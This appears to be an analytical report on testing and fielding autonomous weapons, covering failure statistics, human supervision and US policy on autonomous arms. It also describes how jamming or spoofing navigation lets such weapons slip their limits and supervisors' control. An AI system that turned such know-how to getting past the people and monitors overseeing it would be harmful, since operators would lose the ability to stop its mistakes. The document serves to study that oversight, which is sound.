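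There is better evidence that people limited the damage afterwards. After the second Patriot shootdown, the US Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence, and they did not fire again in that campaign. The restriction probably helped, but the record does not prove it. Both losses had come in roughly the first two weeks of a 30-day campaign. At that rate, about two more would be expected in the second half, but there would still be about a 14 percent chance of none. The number of flights and threats also changed. The restriction also made it harder to stop ballistic missiles, which often arrive before anyone can obtain such approval, and Hawley considers it lucky that Iraq had no more of them to fire.

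Nobody could have imposed that restriction on weapons already in flight and out of contact. Even when there is a supervisor, he or she can take a long time to react. The Gettysburg fired two missiles in about a minute, and the battle watch captain then let nearly five minutes pass without ordering a stop. At that rate of fire, an automatic weapon could have launched about ten missiles in five minutes.

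An army could find out how such a weapon would perform without a crew by running its software on radar recordings from exercises and operations, then comparing the friendly aircraft the software would have attacked with those the crews attacked. The recordings would have to include cases of broken IFF equipment, interference and lost radio links.

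## How far does a controlled setting reduce the risk?

Scharre had limited, controlled settings in mind for very simple weapons. Most of the limits give a weapon fewer chances to fail or reduce the harm it can do before it stops, but none of them improves its software.

### What each limit changes

The expected harm from a weapon is:

expected harm = failure rate × exposures × damage per failure

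The damage per failure includes every mistaken attack that follows from one failure until someone stops the weapon or it stops itself.

Suppose a weapon fails in one of every 10,000 exposures on average and has a million exposures in a campaign. It would fail about 100 times. If its commander cuts both the area it covers and the time it is active to a tenth, exposures fall to 10,000 and expected failures to one. At least one failure is still more likely than not.

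This calculation assumes that friendly aircraft fly evenly across the whole area. If 90 percent of them use an air corridor inside the tenth of the area that the commander keeps, the smaller area removes only 10 percent of the exposures, and the expected number of failures after both cuts rises from one to nine. A commander who knows about the corridor can keep the weapon out of it and bring the expected number well below one.

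| Limit | What it mainly reduces |
|---|---|
| Smaller area | Exposures |
| Shorter duration | Exposures |
| Narrower type of target | Failure rate, if fewer harmless objects resemble the target |
| No civilians in the area | Exposures of civilians, and damage per failure |
| Less ammunition | Damage per failure |
| Fewer weapons active at once | Damage per failure, if the weapons share a fault |
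| A way to stop the weapon | Damage per failure |

Limiting the number of active weapons helps only if people use the time between launches to check for mistakes. Suppose an army has 100 munitions with a shared fault that will make each one attack a wrong target that day. If it launches them all at once, it will make 100 mistaken attacks. If it launches ten at a time and checks the results before the next launch, it will make ten, provided the check reveals the mistake and the army stops launching.

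Testers also need fewer trials when a weapon will have fewer exposures in service. At the earlier ratio of three failure-free trials for every exposure, a million exposures would require three million trials, but 100 would require only 300, which a well-funded programme might manage. Testers can also reproduce one stretch of open sea on a test range more easily than every place where a war might happen.

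### Four ways to attack a radar

A weapon's damage potential is the harm it could do if it failed, before someone stopped it or it stopped itself. According to Scharre, this depends on the weapon's warhead, rate of fire, ammunition and reach, the kind of target, and the time before anyone can correct the weapon. An intercontinental bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of bombs therefore has a far higher damage potential than a small drone with a pistol, even if both are fully autonomous.

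Scharre compares four weapons that hunt radars. The HARM missile and the Harpy loitering munition are real. The other two are hypothetical drones that fire missiles and return to base, one of which needs a person's approval for each attack. He assumes all four could use the same sensor and targeting software, so the same fault could affect them all.

| Weapon | Time in the air | Wrong targets it could attack in one flight | How people can prevent more attacks |
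|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | About 4.5 minutes | One | Fire no more missiles |
| Harpy | Over 2.5 hours | One | Launch no more, though those in the air may be beyond recall |
| Drone that needs approval | Many hours | One before the operator can react | Refuse the next request |
| Drone that needs no approval | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as its missiles can hit | None until it runs out of missiles or returns |

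A HARM and a Harpy can each destroy only one radar, but the Harpy is more likely to destroy the wrong one because it searches a wide area for more than 30 times as long. Suppose the sensor mistakes one civilian radar in 100 for a military one. If one civilian radar is in the HARM's view during its short flight, the missile has a 1 percent chance of mistaking it for a target. A Harpy that passes 20 civilian radars before it finds a military one has an 18 percent chance of attacking a civilian radar first.

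A HARM crew launches the missile with a particular radar in mind, so it can consider whether that radar is in a city. A Harpy crew can judge only whether attacking radars in the search area is acceptable in general. A limit on the area therefore has to replace a judgement about each target.

Each Harpy can attack only one target, but that limit protects people much less when an army uses many Harpies. A crew that launched one every three minutes would have about 50 in the air by the time the first ran out of fuel. If they all had the same fault and the crew couldn't recall them, they could attack about 50 wrong targets, more than a drone with six missiles could.

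Scharre's ranking also assumes that the operator of the third weapon notices the first mistake. An operator who approves whatever the drone recommends, or who records the destroyed civilian radar as a success, will approve the next mistake too. The drone that needs approval could then do nearly as much damage as the one that doesn't.

A reusable drone creates another danger because its owner can send it on patrol before any fighting has started. A government would launch a Harpy only to destroy something, but it might well send a reusable drone to watch a disputed border during a crisis. If that drone is fully autonomous, it could start a war by attacking an enemy radar that would be a proper target only once fighting had begun. Better target recognition would not prevent this, because the software would have identified the radar correctly.

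### The person as a safeguard

Scharre writes that people using a weapon may do three jobs, which are to operate it, judge whether an attack is justified, and step in as a fail-safe when something goes wrong. Machines have taken over much of the operating, but Scharre thinks the other two jobs would be far harder for them to take over.

He gives an example from the war over Kosovo. On 17 April 1999, the crew of an American F-15E launched a guided weapon at coordinates where their headquarters believed there was a Serbian radar. An officer on board steered the weapon using the picture from its nose camera. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The recording later showed a Serbian Orthodox church and nothing that anyone could positively identify as a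 radar. A weapon that flew to the given coordinates would have hit whatever was there.

C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at bases, uses both an automatic safeguard and a human operator. Its software tracks friendly aircraft and marks off a sector around each one where the system will not fire. The operator then checks that the target is a rocket or shell, and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, before authorising the shot. This is better than having two people look at the same display, because the operator and the software are likely to make different mistakes.

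A person who fails to prevent the first mistaken attack may still prevent the next. The number of mistaken attacks a failing weapon makes, if it has enough targets, is roughly:

mistaken attacks = rate of fire × time until someone stops it

The number of mistaken attacks is limited by the weapon's ammunition. Suppose a weapon carries 20 missiles and fires two a minute, about the rate at which the USS Gettysburg fired at friendly jets in 2024. If an operator stops it after one minute, it will have made two attacks, and after five minutes, ten. If nobody can stop it, it will make 20. With only four missiles, it would run out after two minutes, so an operator who needed five minutes to stop it wouldn't prevent any attacks.

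When a machine acts much faster than people can react, its supervisor has control in name only. Scharre compares this to giving the passenger of a self-driving car a steering wheel at motorway speed in dense traffic, which he calls "merely the illusion of control". Regulators dealt with the same problem on stock exchanges after May 2010, when automated trading contributed to a crash in which the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 percent in minutes. They introduced automatic pauses in trading after sharp falls. Scharre notes that nobody can impose a pause on both sides in a war, so each military has to build its own. For example, a weapon could hold fire after every two shots until a person released it again. This would limit the damage without requiring anyone to react quickly, but it could be fatal to a ship facing ten missiles.

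Supervision also fails when the weapon loses contact with its operator. Scharre classifies uncrewed vehicles by what they may do when this happens. A "fail-safe" vehicle attacks only targets that a person has already approved. A "fail-dangerous" one may also use limited force to defend itself, and a "fail-deadly" one may attack any new targets it finds. An enemy can therefore make a supervised fail-deadly weapon fully autonomous by jamming its radio link. If the jamming also makes the weapon's sensors less reliable, the operator cannot intervene when intervention is most needed.

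Even limited self-defence can lead to a mistaken attack. The day after a Patriot shot down the British Tornado in 2003, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot destroyed the radar, though nobody died. An uncrewed aircraft with permission to defend itself might well have done the same.

Scharre notes that at least 30 countries have supervised defensive weapons that can fire without waiting for approval, and that people work on or beside all of them. The crew has wired controls and can physically disable the weapon if the software stops responding. A remote operator has only the software and the radio link, so an enemy who hacked into the weapon could both cause a mistaken attack and block the order to stop it.

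### Widening the setting by stages

A military can start with the narrowest useful setting and widen it as evidence accumulates. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, an article on military ethics, recommends gradual deployment and quotes two methods from a 2021 report by Wojton and colleagues. With "graded autonomy", the military slowly lets a system do riskier tasks unsupervised, as hospitals do with newly qualified doctors. With "limited capability fielding", it first approves only some of the system's functions and keeps testing the rest. The article adds that testers need to repeat some of their work whenever the system moves to a new environment.

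Evidence from one setting can support using a weapon in a wider one only for the conditions the two share. Suppose a weapon has had enough failure-free exposures over open sea to show that its failure rate there is below one in 1,000. The navy wants to use it near the coast, where 5 percent of exposures will involve fishing boats, which the weapon has never encountered. If it failed every time it encountered one, its overall failure rate near the coast would be about 5 percent, and its record over open sea would not have revealed this.

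The navy can still build on its earlier tests, though. If testers run 149 trials with fishing boats and see no failures, they can rule out failure rates above 2 percent for that condition. The overall limit near the coast is then 0.95 × 0.1 percent + 0.05 × 2 percent, or about 0.2 percent. Adding one known condition at a time lets testers learn more from each trial. But the calculation is right only if fishing boats are the only new condition that matters, and a coast also brings radar echoes from land, mobile phone masts and other things the navy may not have considered.

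One programme that has widened its tests in this way uses the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that an AI system can fly. The US Air Force Test Pilot School has run the tests with several companies and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the early stages. In August 2020 an AI system defeated an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight. But according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), the AI systems in the simulation had not yet learned to follow safety rules, including those that stop a pilot from breaking the aircraft. Their success was therefore no evidence that they could safely fly a real aircraft.

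In December 2022, AI systems flew the real aircraft, but against simulated opponents and with simulated weapons. A safety pilot was on board, ready to take over. The programme manager reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". Finding such differences is one of the main reasons for an intermediate stage.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to head-on encounters, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. The team also made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights, so the flights did not all test the same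 version.

Until April 2026, the AI flying the X-62A did not have to find its opponent with its own sensors. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that engineers usually simulate the sensor data to study one problem at a time. That month, the AI used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a real T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). The next stage will add a radar and data links.

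A Lockheed Martin executive said these flights showed that the company's AI could "effectively and reliably" turn sensor data into action. The flights are good evidence that the AI can do this, but not that it does so reliably. Even if it never failed an attempt, 27 successes rule out only failure rates above about 10.5 percent.

The tests have also left out much of what makes war difficult. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists four things that the X-62A tests had not included: real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries, and missions other than air combat. The April 2026 flights partly addressed the lack of real sensors. The T-38's crew was on the testers' side, and no enemy tried to jam or deceive the aircraft.

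The programme shows how to widen a setting in steps, but it is much less clear how well the AI had to perform before each step. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reports that officials would not say how often the AI won, citing national security. The head of the Test Pilot School also said there was no way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning. So far, the stages have led to more testing and have not put a weapon into service.

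DARPA also skipped a planned stage with smaller aircraft, which saved a year or more. Skipping it was reasonable because the aircraft had a safety pilot on board and no live weapons. But a military that fears an attack will have a stronger reason to skip stages, and an uncrewed weapon has no safety pilot.

### When the limits fail

Limits can also fail. In the first example, they cut the expected number of failures from 100 to one. Suppose they don't work in 1 percent of uses, and the weapon then has as many exposures as it would without them. The expected number of failures is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100, or about two instead of one. If the limits don't work in 10 percent of uses, it is about 11.

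A boundary on a map works only if the weapon can determine its position accurately. An enemy can jam satellite navigation, which can leave the weapon without a reliable position, or transmit false signals that make it calculate the wrong one. If those signals shift its calculated position by ten kilometres, it may attack targets ten kilometres outside its boundary while calculating that it is still inside. A pilot whose map shows open water will notice a city below. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall, 2017) notes that autonomous systems are vulnerable to such deception in ways that people are not, because they lack common sense and a general frame of reference for spotting faulty data.

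Planners can allow for errors in position by leaving a margin inside the boundary, but this reduces the area the weapon can use. If a weapon may attack within a square ten kilometres wide and its position could be wrong by 2.5 kilometres, it must stay 2.5 kilometres from every edge. That leaves a square five kilometres wide, with a quarter of the original area.

Physical limits are harder to defeat than software limits. A munition that flies at 200 kilometres per hour and carries fuel for 15 minutes can't go much further than 50 kilometres, whatever its software does and whatever signals it receives. A drone with two missiles can't fire a third. A runtime monitor can enforce finer limits, but it may depend on the same navigation signals as the weapon.

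People also fail to apply written limits. In 2007 an American B-52 bomber flew from North Dakota to Louisiana carrying six nuclear weapons, and neither its crew nor the ground staff knew they were there. The weapons stayed on the aircraft unsecured until someone found them the next day. Scharre expects militaries to take less care with autonomous weapons, which are less destructive than nuclear ones and may seem safe because they are precise.

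The setting can also change after launch, even if everyone applied the limits correctly. Suppose civilians enter an empty area once every ten hours on average, at random times. The chance that someone enters is 0.7 percent during a HARM's flight of four and a half minutes, 22 percent during a Harpy's two and a half hours, and 91 percent during a drone's 24-hour patrol. Friendly troops may also advance into the area, or the two sides may agree to a ceasefire. A short duration protects against all such changes, including ones the planners didn't think of.

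Limiting the setting works better for simple weapons than for complex ones, because a commander has to know which conditions to exclude. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* warns that safe settings are harder to identify for AI-enabled weapons than for conventional ones. Restricting a weapon to a mapped area, for example, may not exclude a pattern of light and shadow that confuses its software.

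But some limits work even when nobody understands the weapon. A munition with one warhead and 15 minutes of fuel can destroy only one target within its range, whatever its software does. Limits on duration, ammunition and numbers are therefore the most useful for complex weapons. They are also the limits that armed forces will be most tempted to relax, since they usually buy more complex weapons to use them in more places and for longer.

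### What restriction costs

Limiting a weapon to a smaller area and a shorter flight gives it fewer chances to find the enemy as well as fewer chances to make mistakes. Suppose that, in the million exposures of the first example, the weapon would have destroyed 1,000 enemy targets and made 100 mistaken attacks. If the limits cut both numbers by a factor of 100, it would destroy ten targets and make one mistaken attack. The ratio of mistakes to targets destroyed would be the same, and 990 of the 1,000 targets would remain.

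If other weapons have to destroy those 990 targets, the total number of mistakes depends on how accurate those weapons are. If they make one mistaken attack for every 20 targets, the total is about 50, half what it would have been without the limits. At one for every five, it is about 199, nearly double what it would have been.

The best limits exclude many more friendly or civilian objects than enemy ones. Suppose a stretch of open sea contains a tenth of the enemy targets but only a thousandth of the exposures. A weapon used only there would destroy 100 targets and make an expected 0.1 mistaken attacks, or one per 1,000 targets destroyed instead of one per ten.

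Scharre gives several reasons to accept the remaining drawbacks. He thinks it is unclear how much militaries need fully autonomous weapons for attack, because an enemy's jamming rarely cuts off all communication. Over short distances, jam-resistant radios could still carry a picture of the target to a person in a nearby aircraft, who could approve or refuse the attack. Full autonomy adds very little to a weapon that attacks people on foot, who move slowly enough for someone to check each target. Restricting a weapon also gives up only part of its value, while a failure shared by a whole fleet could destroy much of an army's own force.

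The case against restriction is strongest where communications fail or time is very short. Hall, a retired US Air Force colonel then working as a Joint Staff analyst, argued that fast fighting and poor communications would increase the need for autonomy. He also warned that adversaries may not accept the limits the United States and its allies set for themselves. An enemy who learns the limits can also exploit them. A radar crew that knows a munition can search for only 15 minutes may switch off its radar and wait, although it can't guide missiles while the radar is off. Scharre himself accepts that a country fighting for its survival may reasonably take risks that a stronger one would not.

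These arguments justify autonomy in some places much more than in others. A warship under attack by a dozen missiles may not survive if a person has to approve every shot. The weapon defending it also has a short range, a crew beside it and targets that few civilian objects resemble, so it already operates under several of the limits in the table. A drone that searches a large area of land for targets has few of these protections, and there is usually more time for a person to approve its strikes. Its owners should have to show that human approval is impossible and that the alternatives would cause more mistakes.

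If an enemy accepts no limits on its weapons, an army has good reason to build defences that can react quickly enough to them. This is a weaker argument for using the army's own weapons without limits, because the enemy's choice doesn't make them any more reliable. If they fail often, using them without limits may add mistaken attacks on the army's own troops to the losses the enemy inflicts.

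## What do governments require before fielding, and what do they do?

American policy already calls for many of the precautions that the statistics of rare failures support, including realistic trials, limits on where and for how long a weapon operates, and new tests after changes. But it sets no maximum failure rate. Since 2025 the Pentagon has cut most of the civilian posts in the office that independently checks the trials, while asking Congress for far more money for autonomous weapons.

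### What the American directive demands

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The original's purpose was "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements, the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that still has no clear definition, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

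Before fielding, developers have to check the hardware and software, then test the whole system under realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. They also have to look for unexpected behaviour that emerges when the parts work together. The weapon has to be robust enough to minimise failures, but the directive doesn't define "enough", so a programme could offer either 30 or 30,000 firings without a failure as evidence.

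A single maximum rate for every weapon would make little sense, because some weapons will have far more exposures than others. Reviewers could instead ask each programme for the highest failure rate consistent with its trial results and the number of exposures it expects in service, then multiply the two. The directive doesn't require this calculation.

The directive requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the period and area its commander intended. If it can't, it has to stop or ask the operator for further instructions. But the commander sets those limits, so a weapon could comply whether it searches for 15 minutes or a day.

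After any change to a weapon in service, testers must confirm that its critical safety features still work, using automated tools where they can. These checks catch a fault that breaks something the old tests covered, but they are much less likely to catch a new kind of failure, because nobody has written a test for it yet.

Three senior Pentagon officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second. If the algorithms, targets, environment or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially, the weapon must go through both reviews again. The 2023 revision of the Pentagon's guidance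 also created a working group to help with the reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against fast attacks don't need the senior review, though they still need testing. The exemption is understandable because these weapons have a crew nearby and a narrow task, but the Patriots that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 were of this general kind. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent, which is when programmes are most likely to have skipped some tests.

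Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive showed the department was serious about having a policy, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

### Has the directive changed since May 2026?

At a hearing on 19 May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst, the Republican chair of the subcommittee on emerging threats, said the department was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive was not designed for. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, agreed that the policy "absolutely needs updating", Military Times reports. He cited better technology, what adversaries could now do, and lessons from the war with Iran. He also expected the policy to change more often, with different levels of risk for different weapons.

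On 5 June, President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the department 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the directive every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The deadline was 3 September, but the department appears not to have published a revision by early December, so the 2023 directive is the latest public version.

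The Pentagon may have changed the policy without announcing it. It approved a new version of its doctrine on choosing targets that way in April, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new doctrine describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous ones. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Officials could change that practice without violating the directive, which doesn't require it.

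### Two texts in the Senate

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S. 4697) in the U.S. Senate on 8 June. The bill would put much of the directive into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer drop those rules by memorandum. It covers weapons that use AI to recommend, prioritise or attack targets.

Several of its provisions deal with problems seen in fielded weapons. Trials would have to include realistic civilian activity as well as an adaptive enemy. A supervised defensive weapon would lose its exemption from senior review if its engagement zone covered a densely populated area or essential civilian infrastructure. The testing office would keep a central record of failures and unintended behaviour, which might help crews learn from failures they had not seen themselves.

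The bill would also prohibit an uncrewed weapon that has lost contact from attacking targets that no operator had selected beforehand. This would rule out what Scharre calls "fail-deadly" behaviour. But the bill lets operators select "general classes" of targets, so a lawyer could argue that a munition like the Harpy complies if someone chose "enemy radars" before launch, even though nobody chose the particular radar.

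Like the directive, the bill's testing section sets no maximum failure rate. It does require tests to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the weapon's algorithms. Quick reprogramming helps when a fault appears, but there is less evidence about how each new version performs than there was for the version it replaces.

The Senate referred the bill to its Armed Services Committee. Two days later the committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which is much closer to a rival text from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed than to the referred bill. According to Liang, the committee's version would make the existing senior review a legal requirement, require ways for operators to intervene, and create a record of failures and near misses. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon.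 When Liang wrote in the summer, it was uncertain whether the final law would include the Senate provisions.

### A smaller office to check the tests

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, to eliminate redundant functions and any that the law did not require, and to cut its civilian staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the effects in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) gives its main figures:

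| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 | 173 |
| Programmes per civilian post | 2.1 | 5.8 |

The last row is a rough guide to the workload, because contractors also support the office. GAO says staff cuts were only one of several reasons the office shortened its list. The reorganisation streamlined some processes, but GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes a warning that troops could therefore receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

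The Pentagon's fastest-moving programmes get the least oversight. In February 2026 the office's list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. S. 4697 would require testing on every acquisition route, but it would not by itself restore the staff who check the results.

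The office has also removed all its public reports from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected that publishing evidence on the safety and effectiveness of major weapons is one of the office's most important functions. The Pentagon defends the cuts to the office as a way to save money.

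Independent testers can notice when a programme has run its trials in easy conditions, counted similar runs as separate evidence, or left a known fault unrepaired, as the Army did with the Patriot's identification equipment before 2003. A smaller office will probably catch fewer such cases, and without public reports, outsiders will find it harder to press for repairs. Even with more staff, though, the office could not have tested for one failure in a million.

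### Ten AI projects

In October 2026 GAO published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the department's 2021 principles for responsible AI, which are nonbinding guidance. But four officials said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

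Six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the system in the field. A team that looks hard for risks will usually find some, so this isn't necessarily a bad sign. The other four may have safer systems or may have looked less carefully, and the survey doesn't show which. Ten projects are also too few to show how common any problem is across 300, and some were still at an early stage.

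The answers about monitoring matter most for rare failures, because if trials can't reveal a failure, monitoring in service is the main remaining way to notice it before it has happened many times. The division that teaches staff to apply the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation to address the understaffing, but had not acted on it by 22 October.

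### Letting combat decide what to buy

For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for $55 billion for DAWG, the Pentagon group that develops uncrewed vehicles and autonomous weapons. That is about 240 times the group's budget the year before, which was $225 million. According to Liang, the department proposed in the same request to cut the testing office's budget by two-thirds.

On 30 September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots. He described a model called "warfighting acquisition", which would link troops directly with entrepreneurs and move decisions and money closer to frontline units (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command, and a memorandum of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for its first operational capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal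 Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is still a proposal. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president could create it under existing law, but the budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation.

The project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in a 19 October letter quoted by MeriTalk that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut." They added that nobody would declare the new systems ready on paper.

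They are right that combat supplies evidence that test ranges cannot. The enemy and its jamming are real, and ordinary crews use the weapon under stress. Common failures appear quickly, so if a drone loses its target in one mission out of five, a unit will know within days. A large war could even provide enough missions to reveal fairly rare failures. A drone that makes a mistaken attack once in 10,000 missions would make about ten in 100,000.

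But a competition between weapons would normally end long before then. Suppose two drones each fly 300 combat missions. Drone A destroys its target in 60 percent of missions and makes a mistaken attack once in 1,000. Drone B destroys its target in 50 percent and makes a mistaken attack once in 10,000. Drone A will almost certainly destroy more targets, and there is a 72 percent chance that neither drone will make a mistaken attack. If neither does, the Pentagon would buy Drone A. Over the next 100,000 missions, it would make about 100 mistaken attacks, compared with about ten for Drone B.

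Drone A might still be the better choice, because it would also destroy about 10,000 more targets. But the buyers would have seen only that benefit in the competition, and would not know that they were accepting ten times as many mistaken attacks.

Frequent updates make the evidence even weaker, because each version of the software flies only some of the missions. The record also comes from one enemy in one war. A drone that has coped with Russian jamming for a year may still fail against Chinese jamming.

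Mistakes can also go unnoticed in combat, because a crew may count an attack on the wrong target as a success. If investigators recognised only one mistaken attack in five, they would record only 20 of Drone A's 100 mistaken attacks. An exercise reproduces fewer of the dangers of combat, but the organisers know where every target is and can record each wrong choice without anyone dying.

The plan would therefore work best if a separate body recorded every attack and investigated a sample of the apparent successes. National Law Review expects one task force to handle operational testing, training and deployment. A unit that has trained with a weapon and wants to use it has good reason to report reliability problems, but much less reason to look for attacks that only seemed to succeed.

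### Is delay the greater danger?

Hegseth said in a speech at SpaceX in January 2026 that military AI was a race in which the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He also called committee cycles lasting months and years unacceptable.

A Pentagon memorandum applies this thinking to weapons that shoot down drones. Officials must treat delay as an operational risk and reuse earlier test data for comparable decisions, according to the department's release, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. They may give temporary or conditional approval when testing supports a finding that the risk is low or manageable. They must explain any refusal in writing, and if they don't act within 30 days, the applicant will notify the defence secretary's office. The services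 won't repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

Delay can kill people. Suppose a defensive weapon would save ten lives a month at bases under regular drone attack. If six more months of trials delayed it, 60 people would die whom it could have saved, so the trials would have to prevent more than 60 deaths to be worthwhile. Those months might add 300 firings without a failure, which would rule out only failure rates above 1 percent. No amount of testing can rule out every rare failure, so an official who requires that will never field the weapon.

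The balance is different for a weapon that will sit in a warehouse until a war starts. Delaying it six months for trials leads to more deaths only if the war begins during those months or the delay holds up production. A weapon that searches for targets over land is also more likely to harm civilians than a gun defending a base. The harm from delay and the harm from failure vary greatly between weapons, though Hegseth argues as if military AI were a single race.

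The argument also supports early use within tight limits much better than it supports fewer checks. Many checks look for common faults, such as a radio that doesn't respond or a display that crews misread, and these often take little effort to find. The rule against repeating a safety review is sensible when nothing has changed. But it is hard to decide what counts as a material change, since a few lines of code can alter when a weapon fires. An official who must justify every refusal under a deadline may be inclined to call a change immaterial.

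### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Pentagon argued publicly about whether current AI models belong in fully autonomous weapons. On 9 January Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to Liang, Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The company argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon responded by naming it a supply-chain risk, which required the armed services to stop using its products.

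Michael gave the Pentagon's side at the hearing in May. According to The Cipher Brief, he complained that Anthropic had questioned whether the military used its software appropriately in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. He said this suggested the company was not a reliable partner. He also objected that Anthropic's terms would have prevented uses the department wanted to develop, including battlefield management and directing interceptions. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had accepted the department's terms, which he took as a sign that those terms were reasonable.

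His answer was about who should decide how the military uses AI, not whether the models are reliable enough. Other companies' willingness to sign a contract isn't evidence that they are. But Anthropic sees only part of the system too. A weapon's failure rate also depends on its sensors, its limits and any runtime monitor, and a supplier of one component may know little about these.

Neither argument rested on a published failure rate for such a model in a weapon. Without one, it is reasonable to say that nobody has shown these models to be reliable enough, which is a weaker claim than that they are too unreliable for every use. The lack of a published rate also doesn't mean that a company should have the final say. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, criticised the Pentagon for picking the fight but thought that Congress, not a private company, should set the limits.

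The June memorandum strengthened the government's position. It requires AI for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and calls for tests of reliability. But it also requires agencies to use contract terms that prevent any company from disabling or materially changing a system, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. The administration has not always held to this position. The White House reportedly overruled the Pentagon on Anthropic's contract with the National Security Agency, and the contract dropped the "any lawful use" wording.

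If suppliers can't restrict how the military uses their models, the department must rely more on its own tests and reviews to keep unfit weapons out of the field. A supplier's ban on fully autonomous weapons would matter little if independent testers could reliably stop an unfit weapon, but it matters more after the cuts to the testing office.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Before the conference, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

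The conference gave the experts two more years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal form, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The agreement doesn't require any state to test weapons to a given standard, or to limit where and for how long those weapons may attack.

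Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to go further and proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument to prohibit or restrict these weapons. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus among its 128 members, so a single objection can block a new rule. Brazil's ambassador complained that the technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

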